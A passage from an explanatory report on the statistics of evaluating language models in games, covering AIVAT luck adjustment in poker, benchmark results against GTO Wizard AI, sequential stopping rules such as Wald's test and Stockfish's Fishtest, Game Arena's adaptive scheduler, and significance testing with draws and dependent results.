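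where h runs over the known player's possible hands, v is the result with that hand and w its weight. The second sum covers every deal and every choice e by the known player, and u is the estimated value after it. The corrections also average over the possible hands.

Suppose the known player is a program that has a 30% chance of bluffing and otherwise checks. Its opponent's position is worth an estimated +2 big blinds after a bluff and −1 after a check, so the opponent's expected value before the program acts is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. If the program bluffs, AIVAT subtracts 2.1 from the opponent's score. If it checks, AIVAT adds 0.9. These corrections average zero because 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.7 × 0.9, and they would average zero whatever the estimated values were.

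A wrong strategy is more serious than a wrong value estimate. If the program actually bluffs 40% of the time, the corrections no longer cancel but lower the opponent's score by an average of 0.3 big blinds each time this situation comes up. Playing more hands won't remove this error. The value estimates must also be chosen without looking at the results they adjust.

Burch and colleagues compared the methods on the million hands that their weak program played against itself:

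| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Share of hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 26.0 | 100% |
| Correct for the cards | 21.3 | 67% |
| Also average over one player's possible hands | 16.1 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

The value estimates came from a very simplified version of poker in which most hands were indistinguishable, but AIVAT still cut the number of hands needed tenfold.

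Better estimates of luck reduce the uncertainty further. The poker program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 49 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), with a 95% interval of ±22. Adjusting for luck with AIVAT left the estimate at 49 and narrowed the interval to ±4. One professional, Dmitry Lesnoy, finished about 9 bb/100 ahead of DeepStack, but after the adjustment DeepStack was ahead by 41 ± 14.

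AIVAT also works when only winning counts. DeepStack won 14 of 28 freezeouts, matches that last until one player has all the chips, for an estimated win probability of 50% with a margin of 20 percentage points. Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT to these matches, using each player's share of the chips to estimate its chance of winning. The adjusted win probability was 59%, with a margin of 1.8 points. Reaching that margin by counting wins would take about 3,000 freezeouts.

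AIVAT would also have helped in the 2015 Claudico match. Claudico lost by 9 bb/100 over thirteen days of play, a result on the edge of statistical significance. If AIVAT had cut the standard deviation threefold, the 95% interval would have been about 9 ± 3 instead of 9 ± 9.

The full method is hard to use when two language models play each other. Nobody has a list of how often a model would bet with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and asking it about all of them at every decision would be very expensive. An organiser can still mirror the games and correct for the cards, but the two corrections remove some of the same luck, and correcting for the cards reduced the number of hands needed by only a third in Burch and colleagues' test.

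### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having every model play GTO Wizard AI, whose strategy they know. In 2022 this program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. For the benchmark, published in March 2026, each language model received a text description of the hand and had no calculators or other tools. Adjusting for luck made each model's 5,000 hands about as informative as 50,000 unadjusted hands.

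These are the main results. All figures except the costs are in bb/100.

| Player | Chips won | Luck-adjusted | Standard error | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26 | −16.0 | 3.0 | −22 to −10 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29 | −17.8 | 3.7 | −25 to −11 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22 | −18.2 | 3.9 | −26 to −11 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +21 | −20.4 | 4.4 | −29 to −12 | $323 |
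| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −32 to −12 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −45 | −30.1 | 3.9 | −38 to −23 | $177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30 | −30.8 | 2.3 | −35 to −26 | $72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −25 | −39.2 | 4.9 | −49 to −30 | $123 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −53 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −54 to −29 | $59 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −86 | −60.0 | 7.7 | −75 to −45 | $612 |
| Program that always folds | −63 | −64.6 | 1.7 | −68 to −61 | – |
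| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −159 | −107.9 | 9.1 | −126 to −90 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −173 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −162 to −111 | $403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −190 | −189.7 | 15.3 | −220 to −160 | $3 |

Provost and colleagues' main table gives a ± for each player and describes it as the standard deviation of the match. Their detailed results show that it is one standard error for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models but about 1.96 standard errors for every other player. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's score (±8.6) looks almost three times as uncertain as GPT-5.3's (±3), when the real ratio is about 1.4. The table above uses one standard error throughout.

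A ranking by chips would put GPT-5.4 first and Claude Opus 4.6 second, and both would seem to beat a superhuman program. GPT-5.3 at extra high reasoning, which has the best adjusted score, would come sixth. Three models did clearly worse than a program that folds every hand. The folding program loses less than 75 bb/100 here, probably because GTO Wizard AI also folds some hands before betting.

The top five models are too close to rank reliably. GPT-5.3 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.8 bb/100, but the standard error of that gap is √(3.0² + 3.7²), or about 4.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +11. By the sample-size formula for margins, detecting a true gap of 1.8 with 80% power requires a standard error of 1.8/2.8 = 0.64. At the same noise, that takes about 55 times as many hands, or 275,000 for each model, at a total cost of about $160,000. GPT-5.4 would need about four years to play them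 one after another. GPT-5.3's lead of 14.8 bb/100 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost four standard errors.

The 14 models with reported costs took 1,930 hours and cost $5,208 in total. Running GPT-5.3 at extra high reasoning instead of high cost $753 more and gained 2.1 bb/100, which is well within the noise.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same program over at least 5,000 hands each. They also tried adding advice written by expert players for each type of situation, with rules that narrowed the model's choice of actions. All uncertainties here are one standard error, and the gains are calculated from the two scores.

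| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 12.4 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 8.3 ± 7.0 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 is 2.8 bb/100 ahead of GPT-5.3, which is less than one standard error. The gains from PokerSkill for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are each a little over two standard errors, so they are probably real. Li and colleagues describe the gain as large for all three models, but for Opus 4.7 it is only 1.2 standard errors. The rules without a language model also scored −13.2.

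By June 2026 no language model had beaten GTO Wizard AI, according to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*. Neither paper includes the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models that came later.

### What a near-perfect opponent doesn't test

GTO Wizard AI plays close to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and it doesn't adapt to its opponent. Provost and colleagues point out that it therefore punishes expected-value mistakes, which are actions that lose chips even against perfect play, but not frequency mistakes, which are reasonable actions taken too often or too rarely.

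In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock appears to be perfect against an opponent who picks at random, because they break even, but they lose every game to an opponent who notices the pattern.

In poker, language models take some actions too often and others too rarely. GPT-5.3 reraised an opening bet only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it reraised. So the adjusted score of −16 probably understates how much an adapting opponent could win. GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, which means some of the loss was not due to strategy.

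The benchmark also doesn't show how well a model exploits weak opponents. As Li (2026) notes in a thesis on no-limit hold'em, equilibrium play is safe in the worst case but need not earn the most against weak or biased players. In the 2006 bankroll tournament, for example, Monash BPP lost to Hyperborean but won far more from Teddy, the weakest program, than Hyperborean did. Ranking the two by their results against a near-perfect opponent could easily hide that difference.

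Comparing two models through a fixed program can give the wrong winner, because poker results are often circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If one model's lead over another were the same against every opponent, this indirect comparison would be more efficient than a direct match. It would take four times as many hands, but AIVAT would more than make up for that by cutting the number tenfold, and each hand would need calls to only one language model.

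An organiser can add weaker programs as opponents, such as one that calls too often and one that bluffs too much. Their strategies are known as well, so AIVAT still works. Softmax's ladder includes a deliberately exploitable program called "rock". It also has two tiny poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, which are simple enough that an organiser can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from a given player. This calculation also reveals the frequency mistakes.

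## Decide when to stop playing

A match with a fixed number of games often runs longer than it needs to. An organiser who plans 783 games to detect a 55% win probability will play all of them even if one player wins 70% of the time and about 47 games would usually have been enough. Checking the score during the match and stopping early can save a lot of money, but the organiser has to choose the stopping rule before the first game.

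### Why stopping at the first significant result misleads

Suppose two equal players meet in a 200-game match, and the organiser tests the score at the 5% level after every 40 games. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the organiser stops at the first significant result, though, the players have five chances to drift far enough apart. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall risk for different numbers of equally spaced looks, along with the stricter level that brings it back to 5%:

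| Number of looks | False alarms if each look uses 5% | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests would give a false alarm 23% of the time instead of 14%. The risk grows more slowly here because each look includes the games from the earlier ones, but it never stops growing, and if two equal players played for ever, one of them would be significantly ahead at some point. *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, which is about website experiments, gives a false alarm rate of 26.1% for its worst case, where the experimenter tests after every observation.

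With five looks, the stricter level means a player needs at least 28 wins in the first 40 games instead of 27, and 118 wins in 200 instead of 114. The maximum match length must also be higher to keep the same power. Detecting a 60% win probability with 80% power requires a maximum of about 240 games instead of 194, though many matches will end well before that.

Pocock applied the method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, the difference in response rates was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the method's 1.58% level, so he called it interesting but inconclusive. The correction only works if the number of looks is fixed in advance, and many researchers had no such plan. In his survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 teams had analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had no rule.

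Stopping early also exaggerates the gap between the players, as a short match does. With the stricter level, a match can stop at 40 games only if one player has won at least 70% of them.

In the Tinker test from Uski's forum discussion, the rating software gave the early leader an 88% chance of being the stronger version. Someone willing to stop at 85% would have picked that version, but it was slightly behind by the end of the test.

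### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets an organiser look after every game. The organiser names two possible win probabilities and plays until the results clearly favour one of them. To decide between 50% and 55%:

1. Choose the error rates. Here, a 50% player has a 5% chance of passing as a 55% player, and a 55% player has a 5% chance of passing as a 50% player.
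2. Start a running total at zero. After each win, add ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.095, because a win is 1.1 times as likely for a 55% player as for a 50% player.
3. After each loss, subtract 0.105, because ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.105.
4. Stop when the total reaches +2.94 and choose 55%, or when it reaches −2.94 and choose 50%.

The limits come from the error rates. If α is the chance of wrongly choosing the higher value and β the chance of wrongly choosing the lower one, they are

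$$\text{upper limit} = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower limit} = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5%, the upper limit is ln 19, or 2.94. When the total reaches it, the results so far are 19 times as likely for a 55% player as for a 50% player. This is true of every sequence that ends there, so 50% players end there at most a nineteenth as often as 55% players do. Since 55% players end there about 95% of the time, 50% players do so about 5% of the time. Checking after every game doesn't raise this figure, because the argument covers every possible stopping point.

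The test stops in a player's favour when that player leads by about 29 wins, plus one more for every 20 games played. After 100 games, a score of 60–40 is significant in an ordinary test, but it only brings the running total to 1.5, and this test would not stop until 68–32. If the score stays level, the total falls by about 0.005 per game and reaches the lower limit after about 586 games.

The average length follows from the same numbers. For a 50% player, the total falls by 0.005 per game on average. It ends at −2.94 in 95% of tests and at +2.94 in 5%, an average of −2.65. The average length is therefore about 2.65/0.005, or 530 games, and it is almost the same for a 55% player. A fixed match with the same two error rates needs

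$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 1.645\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}080$$

games. (The earlier figure of 783 games was for a two-sided test with a one-in-five chance of missing the gap.) The sequential test therefore halves the average number of games, but about 9% of tests still take more than 1,080.

### When the true rate lies between the two values

If the true win probability is halfway between 50% and 55%, the running total has no tendency to rise or fall. It wanders until it happens to reach one of the limits, and each conclusion is equally likely. These figures use a bell-curve approximation:

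| True win probability | Share of tests that choose 55% | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Under 0.1% | 200 |
| 50% | 5% | 530 |
| 51% | 15% | 690 |
| 52.5% | 50% | 860 |
| 54% | 85% | 690 |
| 55% | 95% | 530 |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 200 |

Even in the worst case, tests average fewer than 1,080 games, but 27% of them run longer than that. An organiser with a limited budget should set a maximum number of games in advance and report a test as undecided if it reaches that limit.

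Some tests stay in this middle range for a long time. Blass, in *SPRT questions*, posted a test of the chess program Stockfish whose running total was only 0.72 after 233,707 games. The test compared gains of 0 and 4.5 points on a rating scale that adjusts for draws, and the measured gain was about 2.3, almost exactly halfway between them. He also asked what would happen if a change could pass with any value for the upper gain. Choosing that value after seeing the results would bring back the problem of repeated looking, because each extra value gives an equal player another chance to pass.

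*Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, points out that the test only shows which of the two values fits better, so choosing 55% doesn't mean that the true rate is 55%. The final score is also a poor estimate of the true rate, because it depends on when the test stopped. A test that chooses 55% after 200 games ends with a score of about 60%, while one that does so after 1,000 games ends with about 54%.

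The two values should be as far apart as the smallest gap that matters. In a test reported in *sprt and margin of error*, the chess program Komodo, looking eight moves deep, played a version that looked seven deep (counting each side's move separately). The settings were for detecting gains of a few Elo points, and the test ran until the score was 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, a gap of about 160 points. Gary Linscott replied that someone expecting a gap of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different settings.

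Testing win rates that are further apart makes the test affordable for language models. Deciding between a 50% and a 60% win rate takes about 130 games on average, compared with 265 for a fixed match with the same error rates. At Game Arena's average price for poker, that is about $4,500 instead of $9,200.

### How Stockfish's developers test changes

Stockfish's volunteers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a public system that runs on other people's computers, according to Stockfish's *Get involved*. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change usually has to pass two sequential tests against the current version. Each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first test, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the second. Contributors should never stop a standard test themselves, except to fix a critical bug very early on.

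According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the first test compares gains of 0 and 2 points, and the second compares gains of 0.5 and 2.5. Developers of weaker programs typically use 0 and 10 because they still find larger improvements. To check that a simplification does no harm, developers lower both values. For Stockfish, they compare a loss of 1.75 points with a gain of 0.25.

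These points are in normalised Elo, which divides the gap in average score by the spread of the results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that this unit is used because the expected length of a test then depends only on the two values, whatever the draw rate or openings. With values two points apart, a test is expected to take about 160,000 games if the true gain equals either value and about 260,000 if it is halfway between them.

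Requiring a change to pass two tests makes false alarms rare. A change with no effect passes the first test 5% of the time and the second about 1% of the time, so it passes both about once in 1,700 attempts. A change worth 2 points at both speeds passes both tests about 77% of the time.

Fishtest also scores games in pairs. Both games in a pair start from the same opening, with the colours swapped, and a version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. If an opening favours White, White will often win both games, and the pair ends 1–1. Treating the two games as independent would overestimate the noise, so the test would take longer than necessary.

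Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) reports a change that passed two tests at very long time controls. The first test stopped with a running total of 2.95, just above the limit, after 78,172 games, or 39,086 pairs. About 64% of the pairs ended 1–1. The variance of a pair's score was 0.090, compared with 0.256 for independent games with the same numbers of wins, draws and losses. Scoring in pairs therefore cut the number of games needed by about 65%.

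The benefit of pairing games can be much smaller. In the chess programmers' guide, a test of 4,186 games has a pair variance only about 3% lower than if the games were independent. The openings may have been more balanced, or the programs may have played less consistently. As with mirrored poker games, the benefit depends on how often the same starting position leads to the same kind of result.

The May 2026 change gained about 1.4 Elo points in its first test and 2.4 in the second, which took 44,360 games. In a separate run at the short time control, it was 1.5 ± 1.5 points weaker than the old version. Passing both tests therefore supports the change only at very long time controls.

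### Game Arena's adaptive scheduler

An arena with many players has a different problem. It has to divide its budget among hundreds of pairs, most of which are not close. Plomecka and colleagues describe a scheduler that gives fewer games to pairs whose order already seems clear. It works separately for each of the ten games and repeats these steps about every four minutes:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far. The fit pulls strengths slightly towards zero, so that a model that has won every game doesn't get an infinite rating.
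2. For each pair, divide the difference in strength by its standard error and look up the bell curve. The result is the confidence q, which runs from 0.5 for no information about the order to 1 for near certainty.
3. Reduce the pair's target number of games if q is above 0.95.
4. Request more games for pairs that are below their targets, counting games already in progress.

If T is the full target, the reduced target is

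$$T_{\text{reduced}} = \left\lfloor (1 - x^3)\,T \right\rfloor, \qquad x = \frac{q - 0.95}{0.05} \quad \text{for } q > 0.95$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a full target of 100 and q = 0.98, x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216, so the target is 78. If the pair has already played 60 games, the scheduler requests 18 more. At q = 0.96 the target is still 99, at 0.99 it is 48, and at 1 it is zero. If later results lower q, the target goes up again and the pair can resume play.

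Each target covers one seat order, so a chess pair with a target of 20 can play at most 40 games. The scheduler finishes any mirrored pair it has started, even if q has risen since.

The scheduler checks the results constantly, so it could have the same problem as repeated significance tests. The cubic rule limits this by requiring stronger evidence for earlier stops. After two chess games in each seat order, a pair stops only if the gap is at least 2.8 standard errors. This threshold falls to 2.3 after ten games in each order and to 1.6 after 19. The rule resembles a sequential test with strict early limits, but it isn't based on a chosen error rate.

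By November 2026, the arena had played 147,015 games, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed to play every scheduled pair to its limit. This cost $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their limits on average, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. Adding 16 new models took 81,636 games instead of 223,160.

### Does the scheduler give the right ranking?

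The savings are useful only if the shorter schedule gives nearly the same ranking. To check this, Plomecka and colleagues drew on all 6,120 games of the earlier 18-model chess tournament. They replayed the games in 200 random orders, letting the scheduler request results as if the tournament were live. For comparison, they divided the same number of games equally among all pairs.

| | Scheduler | Equal shares |
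|---|---|---|
| Games used, on average | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Runs with the same top five as the full tournament | 100% | 54.5% |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| The same, for the six pairs within 40 points | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Typical error in ratings | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

Splitting games equally among pairs took about 2.5 times as many games to agree with the full ranking as closely as the scheduler did. The scheduler saved the most games on unevenly matched pairs. Pairs more than 400 points apart stopped after an average of 2.4 games.

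The scheduler didn't help to identify the champion. The top two models in the full tournament were almost level, and the scheduler ranked the runner-up first in 77.5% of the runs, compared with 47% for equal shares. This doesn't show that the scheduler was wrong, because the full tournament is also a limited sample. The replay covers only chess, because completing the full schedule for the current ten games would cost another $2.37 million.

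Plomecka and colleagues also simulated tournaments between players of known strength. With 30 players, the scheduler used 71% fewer games than a full schedule and put 97.4% of pairs in the right order, compared with 98.1% for the full schedule. Among pairs with q above 0.95, the order was right 99.87% of the time. Each simulated player had a single strength that applied against every opponent, so the simulations couldn't test how the scheduler handles circular results.

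Plomecka and colleagues warn against reading q as a calibrated probability, so a pair with q = 0.98 doesn't necessarily have a 98% chance of being in the right order. In the two team games, q was too high because the scheduler counted each game played as four separate results, since each team has two players. In simulations of Word Association, 1.68% of confident pairs were in the wrong order under this rule, compared with 0.26% when each game counted once. The rule also overstates the savings in the team games, but the savings in the other eight games were still 61.9%.

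The choice of games can also change the ratings. In another simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model, then added it back and let the scheduler choose its games. The three top-ranked models ended 61 to 71 points below their usual overall ratings. A single rating can't fully describe strengths that vary from one game to another, so the rating depends on how many of a model's games are against similarly rated opponents. The scheduler chose more of these games, which pulled the models' ratings towards the middle.

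### Which method to use

Wald's test is better for a single question, such as whether a new version of a program beats the old one. The organiser chooses the two win probabilities and the error rates. The test needs only the games between those two players, so it works even when their results against other opponents would be misleading.

Running a sequential test on every pair in a large arena takes too many games. Even when the test compares win rates as far apart as 50% and 60%, a player needs at least 17 wins in a row to reach the upper limit. In Game Arena's chess, 711 pairs have played each other, so these tests would take more than 12,000 games even if one side won every game in every pair. The scheduler used 8,838 games in total, because results against shared opponents can settle a pair's order after only a few direct games.

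The scheduler is therefore the better choice for ranking a whole field, unless someone needs a known error rate for a particular pair. If two models rank close together and the choice between them matters, the organiser can run a sequential test on that pair. The test should use new games and start its running total at zero, because the earlier results were used to choose the pair.

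## Test whether the gap between two players is real

In Game Arena's poker, GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 games against Claude Opus 5 and lost 82, with no draws. The match ran to the arena's limit of 200 games, so nobody stopped it at a moment that suited one side. We can test whether the gap is real by assuming that the two models are equally good and working out how often luck alone would produce a score like this.

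### The exact test

If the models are equal, each game is a fair coin toss. The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of all the scores at least as lopsided as the real one. Either model could have come out ahead, so the sum counts both directions:

$$p\text{-value} = 2\sum_{k=118}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\frac{1}{2^{200}} \approx 0.013$$

Two equal players would produce a score of 118–82 or more lopsided, in either direction, in about 1.3% of 200-game matches, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With 200 games, a player needs at least 115 wins to pass the exact test, one more than with the bell-curve approximation.

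The p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equal, so it is not the probability that they are. Suppose someone gave exact equality a 50% chance before the match and considered every other win probability equally likely. After 118–82, they should still give equality a chance of about 31%. A score of exactly 118–82 has a probability of 0.22% if the models are equal and 0.50% on average if they are not, and 0.22/(0.22 + 0.50) is 31%. Few people would think exact equality that likely for two different models, but the example shows how much the p-value can differ from the probability of equality.

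The p-value also depends on how someone chose the match. If all the models in Game Arena's poker table were equal and each of the 378 pairs played 200 games, about five pairs would finish at least as far apart as 118–82, so a pair picked for its striking score needs a much stricter test. Plomecka and colleagues chose these two models because their overall ratings were nearly the same, which reduces this problem. Of the nine games they compared the two models in, only the Coin Game was closer than poker.

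Results against other opponents support the same conclusion. Sol is 42 points ahead in the arena's poker ratings, which are fitted to all 29,932 poker games. That lead implies a win probability of 56%.

### The Wilson interval

The 95% interval shows how large the gap could be. The usual formula takes the measured win rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval instead includes every win probability that would put the measured rate within 1.96 of its own standard errors. For k wins in n games, its limits are

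$$\frac{k + 1.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{k(n-k)}{n} + 0.96}}{n + 3.84}$$

For 118 wins in 200 games, this gives (119.92 ± 13.77)/203.84, or 52.1% to 65.6%, which puts Sol's lead between 14 and 112 Elo points. Someone who cares only about win probabilities above 55% can't yet be sure that Sol's lead is large enough.

The 95% is how often intervals calculated this way contain the true value, not the share of future matches that will end inside this range. Chance alone would typically make the win rate in a second 200-game match differ from the first by about 5 percentage points, even if nothing about the models changed. The interval also applies only to these two models with this harness and prompt.

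For 200 games, the usual formula gives almost the same answer, 52.2% to 65.8%, but it is less reliable for shorter matches. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often its interval contains the true value. For equal players, it does so 95.1% of the time after 17 games but only 91.9% after 40, which is Game Arena's limit for most of its games. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian one, for 40 games or fewer. For longer matches, they recommend adding two wins and two losses and then using the usual formula. Here that means 120 wins in 204 games, which again gives 52.1% to 65.6%.

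Even the Wilson interval is too narrow for very short matches. After a 5–0 sweep it runs from 57% to 100%, which excludes the 50% win rate expected of equal players. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which does not rule out equal players at the 5% level. The exact test is the better choice for matches of fewer than about ten games.

### Draws

Suppose a player wins 20 games, loses 10 and draws 70. Counting each draw as half a win, it scores 55%, the same as a player that wins 55 games and loses 45. But the match with draws is less noisy, because most of its results are exactly in the middle. For W wins, D draws and L losses in n games, the score s and the variance of a single game are

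$$s = \frac{W + D/2}{n}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{W + D/4}{n} - s^2$$

and the standard error of the score is √(variance/n).

| Result | Score | Variance per game | Standard error | Standard errors from even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wins, 10 losses, 70 draws | 55% | 0.0725 | 2.7 points | 1.9 |
| 55 wins, 45 losses | 55% | 0.2475 | 5.0 points | 1.0 |

Neither result passes a 5% test, but the first is much closer.

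A quick alternative is (W − L)/√(W + L), which gives 10/√30 = 1.8 for the first match. It leaves out draws because they don't favour either player. The exact test can ignore them for the same reason and treat the match as 20 wins in 30 games, which gives a p-value of 0.10. For 55 wins and 45 losses, the p-value is 0.37. Draws still matter for the size of the gap, since 55% of the points is a much smaller lead than two thirds of the decisive games.

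These methods can disagree when few games are decisive. In Game Arena's Bargaining, Sol won eight games against Opus 5, lost two and drew 12. The variance formula puts Sol's score 2.1 standard errors above even (p = 0.04), the quick formula puts it 1.9 above (p = 0.06), and the exact test on the ten decisive games gives p = 0.11. The exact test is the safest choice here.

Some programmers ask for much stronger evidence. CodinGame's *Statistical significance*, a guide for people who write game-playing bots, computes T = (W − L)²/n for W wins and L losses in n games without draws. It suggests waiting until T reaches about 50, which luck would produce less than once in a trillion tries, and then repeating the whole run. The guide's matches are cheap enough to run 5,000 to 10,000 times. The 118–82 result has a T of 6.5. A model that wins 60% of its poker games would need about 1,250 games to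 reach 50, which would cost roughly $43,500 in Game Arena.

### Margins and large pots

Testing chips won can give a different result from testing games won. In the ten-model poker tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, Grok 4 won 27 big blinds per 100 hands overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from lopsided matches, including one against GPT-5 mini in which it won 90% of the games.

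The standard test for margins is the t-test. If a player's average margin over n games is x̄ and the margins have a standard deviation of s, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

With 50 games, the result is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 2.0 or below about −2.0. With ten games the threshold is 2.26, because ten results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

In *Poker Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6 won an average of 315 chips per game over 50 games, with a standard deviation of 715. That gives a t-statistic of 3.1, so the profit is very unlikely to be luck. Grok 4, in second place, averaged 74 chips with a standard deviation of 455. That gives a t-statistic of only 1.2, so Grok 4 may have no edge over the table.

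The same study tested whether notes from earlier games helped the models, using ten paired games for each. With the notes, GPT-5.4 gained 115 chips per game (t = 1.72), Kimi K2 lost 109 (t = −1.84) and Claude lost 43 (t = −1.92). None of these results reaches the threshold of 2.26 for significance at the 5% level, and GPT-5.4's 95% interval runs from a loss of about 36 chips per game to a gain of about 265. The study still concludes that memory helps GPT-5.4, hurts Kimi K2 and leaves Claude unchanged, although Claude's result is the furthest from zero in standard errors.

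The t-test assumes that the average margin follows a bell curve. This becomes approximately true with enough hands, but a few huge pots can greatly increase the number needed. Suppose a player wins 1 big blind in 99% of hands and loses 99 in the other 1%, so it has no edge. About 37% of the time, it will play 100 hands without a loss and show a profit of 100 big blinds with no variation between hands. A t-test on those hands would have a standard error of zero, which would make the profit look certain.

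The same thing happens in real poker, though less severely. If the standard deviation is 13 big blinds per hand and one hand in 100 wins or loses a full stack of 100 big blinds, those hands alone account for about 60% of the variance. A 200-hand sample has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Its measured standard deviation would then be about 8 big blinds, and its interval would be about a third too narrow.

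Testing the totals of whole games instead of single hands reduces the problem, since a total over 100 hands is much closer to a bell curve. With 30 or more game totals and no single game that dominates, the t-test is usually good enough. A simple check is to remove the largest result and see whether the conclusion changes.

The other is the bootstrap, which uses the results themselves in place of a bell curve:

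1. Take the n game margins and draw n of them at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average of the new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The rest form the 95% interval.

The bootstrap is useful when the margins are lopsided, or for numbers with no simple standard error, such as a rating. But it only resamples the observed results, so it can't include a pot that was never played. In the example of the player who wins 1 big blind at a time, every bootstrap average would also be exactly 1.

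### When results are not independent

All these tests assume that results are independent, which is often false for poker hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reset the chip stacks before every hand of their tournament, but the models saw the full history of their 100-hand game, including both players' private cards from each finished hand. A model that misread its opponent early on could make the same mistake for the rest of the game. In *Poker Arena*, the stacks also carried over and the blinds rose every five hands, so one bad hand could affect all the later ones. Its 1,000 hands count as 50 independent results at most, and fewer if the models learn from one game to the next.

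Provost and colleagues avoided most of this by resetting the stacks before every hand and giving the models no memory of earlier hands. Counting single hands is reasonable in that set-up.

The solution is to treat each session as one result. Suppose player A plays ten sessions of 100 hands against player B, with these results in big blinds: +260, −190, +310, +40, −150, +280, +220, −110, +350 and −10. The average is +100 bb/100. Suppose also that the results of single hands have a standard deviation of 13 big blinds.

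| Method | Standard error (bb/100) | 95% interval (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate hands | 41 | +19 to +181 |
| Ten sessions, t-test | 65 | −48 to +248 |
| Ten sessions, bootstrap | 62 | about −22 to +222 |

Counting hands separately makes A look like a clear winner, but counting sessions shows that A could easily be the weaker player. A correlation of only about 0.015 between hands in the same session is enough to cause this difference, because each hand is linked to 99 others. The bootstrap interval is a little too narrow because it doesn't allow for the error in estimating the spread from only ten sessions. The t-test is the better choice with so few sessions.

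An organiser who has only the single-hand results can get the same standard error from a formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a version for exam questions that come in groups, which Miller derived. It can be rearranged as

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(x_i - \bar{x})\Big)^2}$$

where n is the number of hands, c runs over the sessions and i over the hands in each session. It gives 62 bb/100 for the example, the same as the bootstrap.

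This mistake is common in tests of language models. When a model answers the same questions repeatedly, the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, and resamples whole questions to avoid this error.

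With mirrored games, treating the two results as independent usually has the opposite effect and makes the interval too wide. If the 10% narrowing that Plomecka and colleagues found for poker intervals holds for the match between Sol and Opus 5, the p-value falls from 0.013 to about 0.005. Stockfish's test system does the calculation with both pairs and single games, and uses the difference to estimate how unbalanced its opening positions are.

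The unit of analysis should generally be the largest group of results that share something, such as a session, a seed, or a mirrored pair of sessions. If the models keep notes throughout the match, no unit within it is fully independent, and the only safe method is to repeat the match from a fresh start.

### The Bayesian alternative

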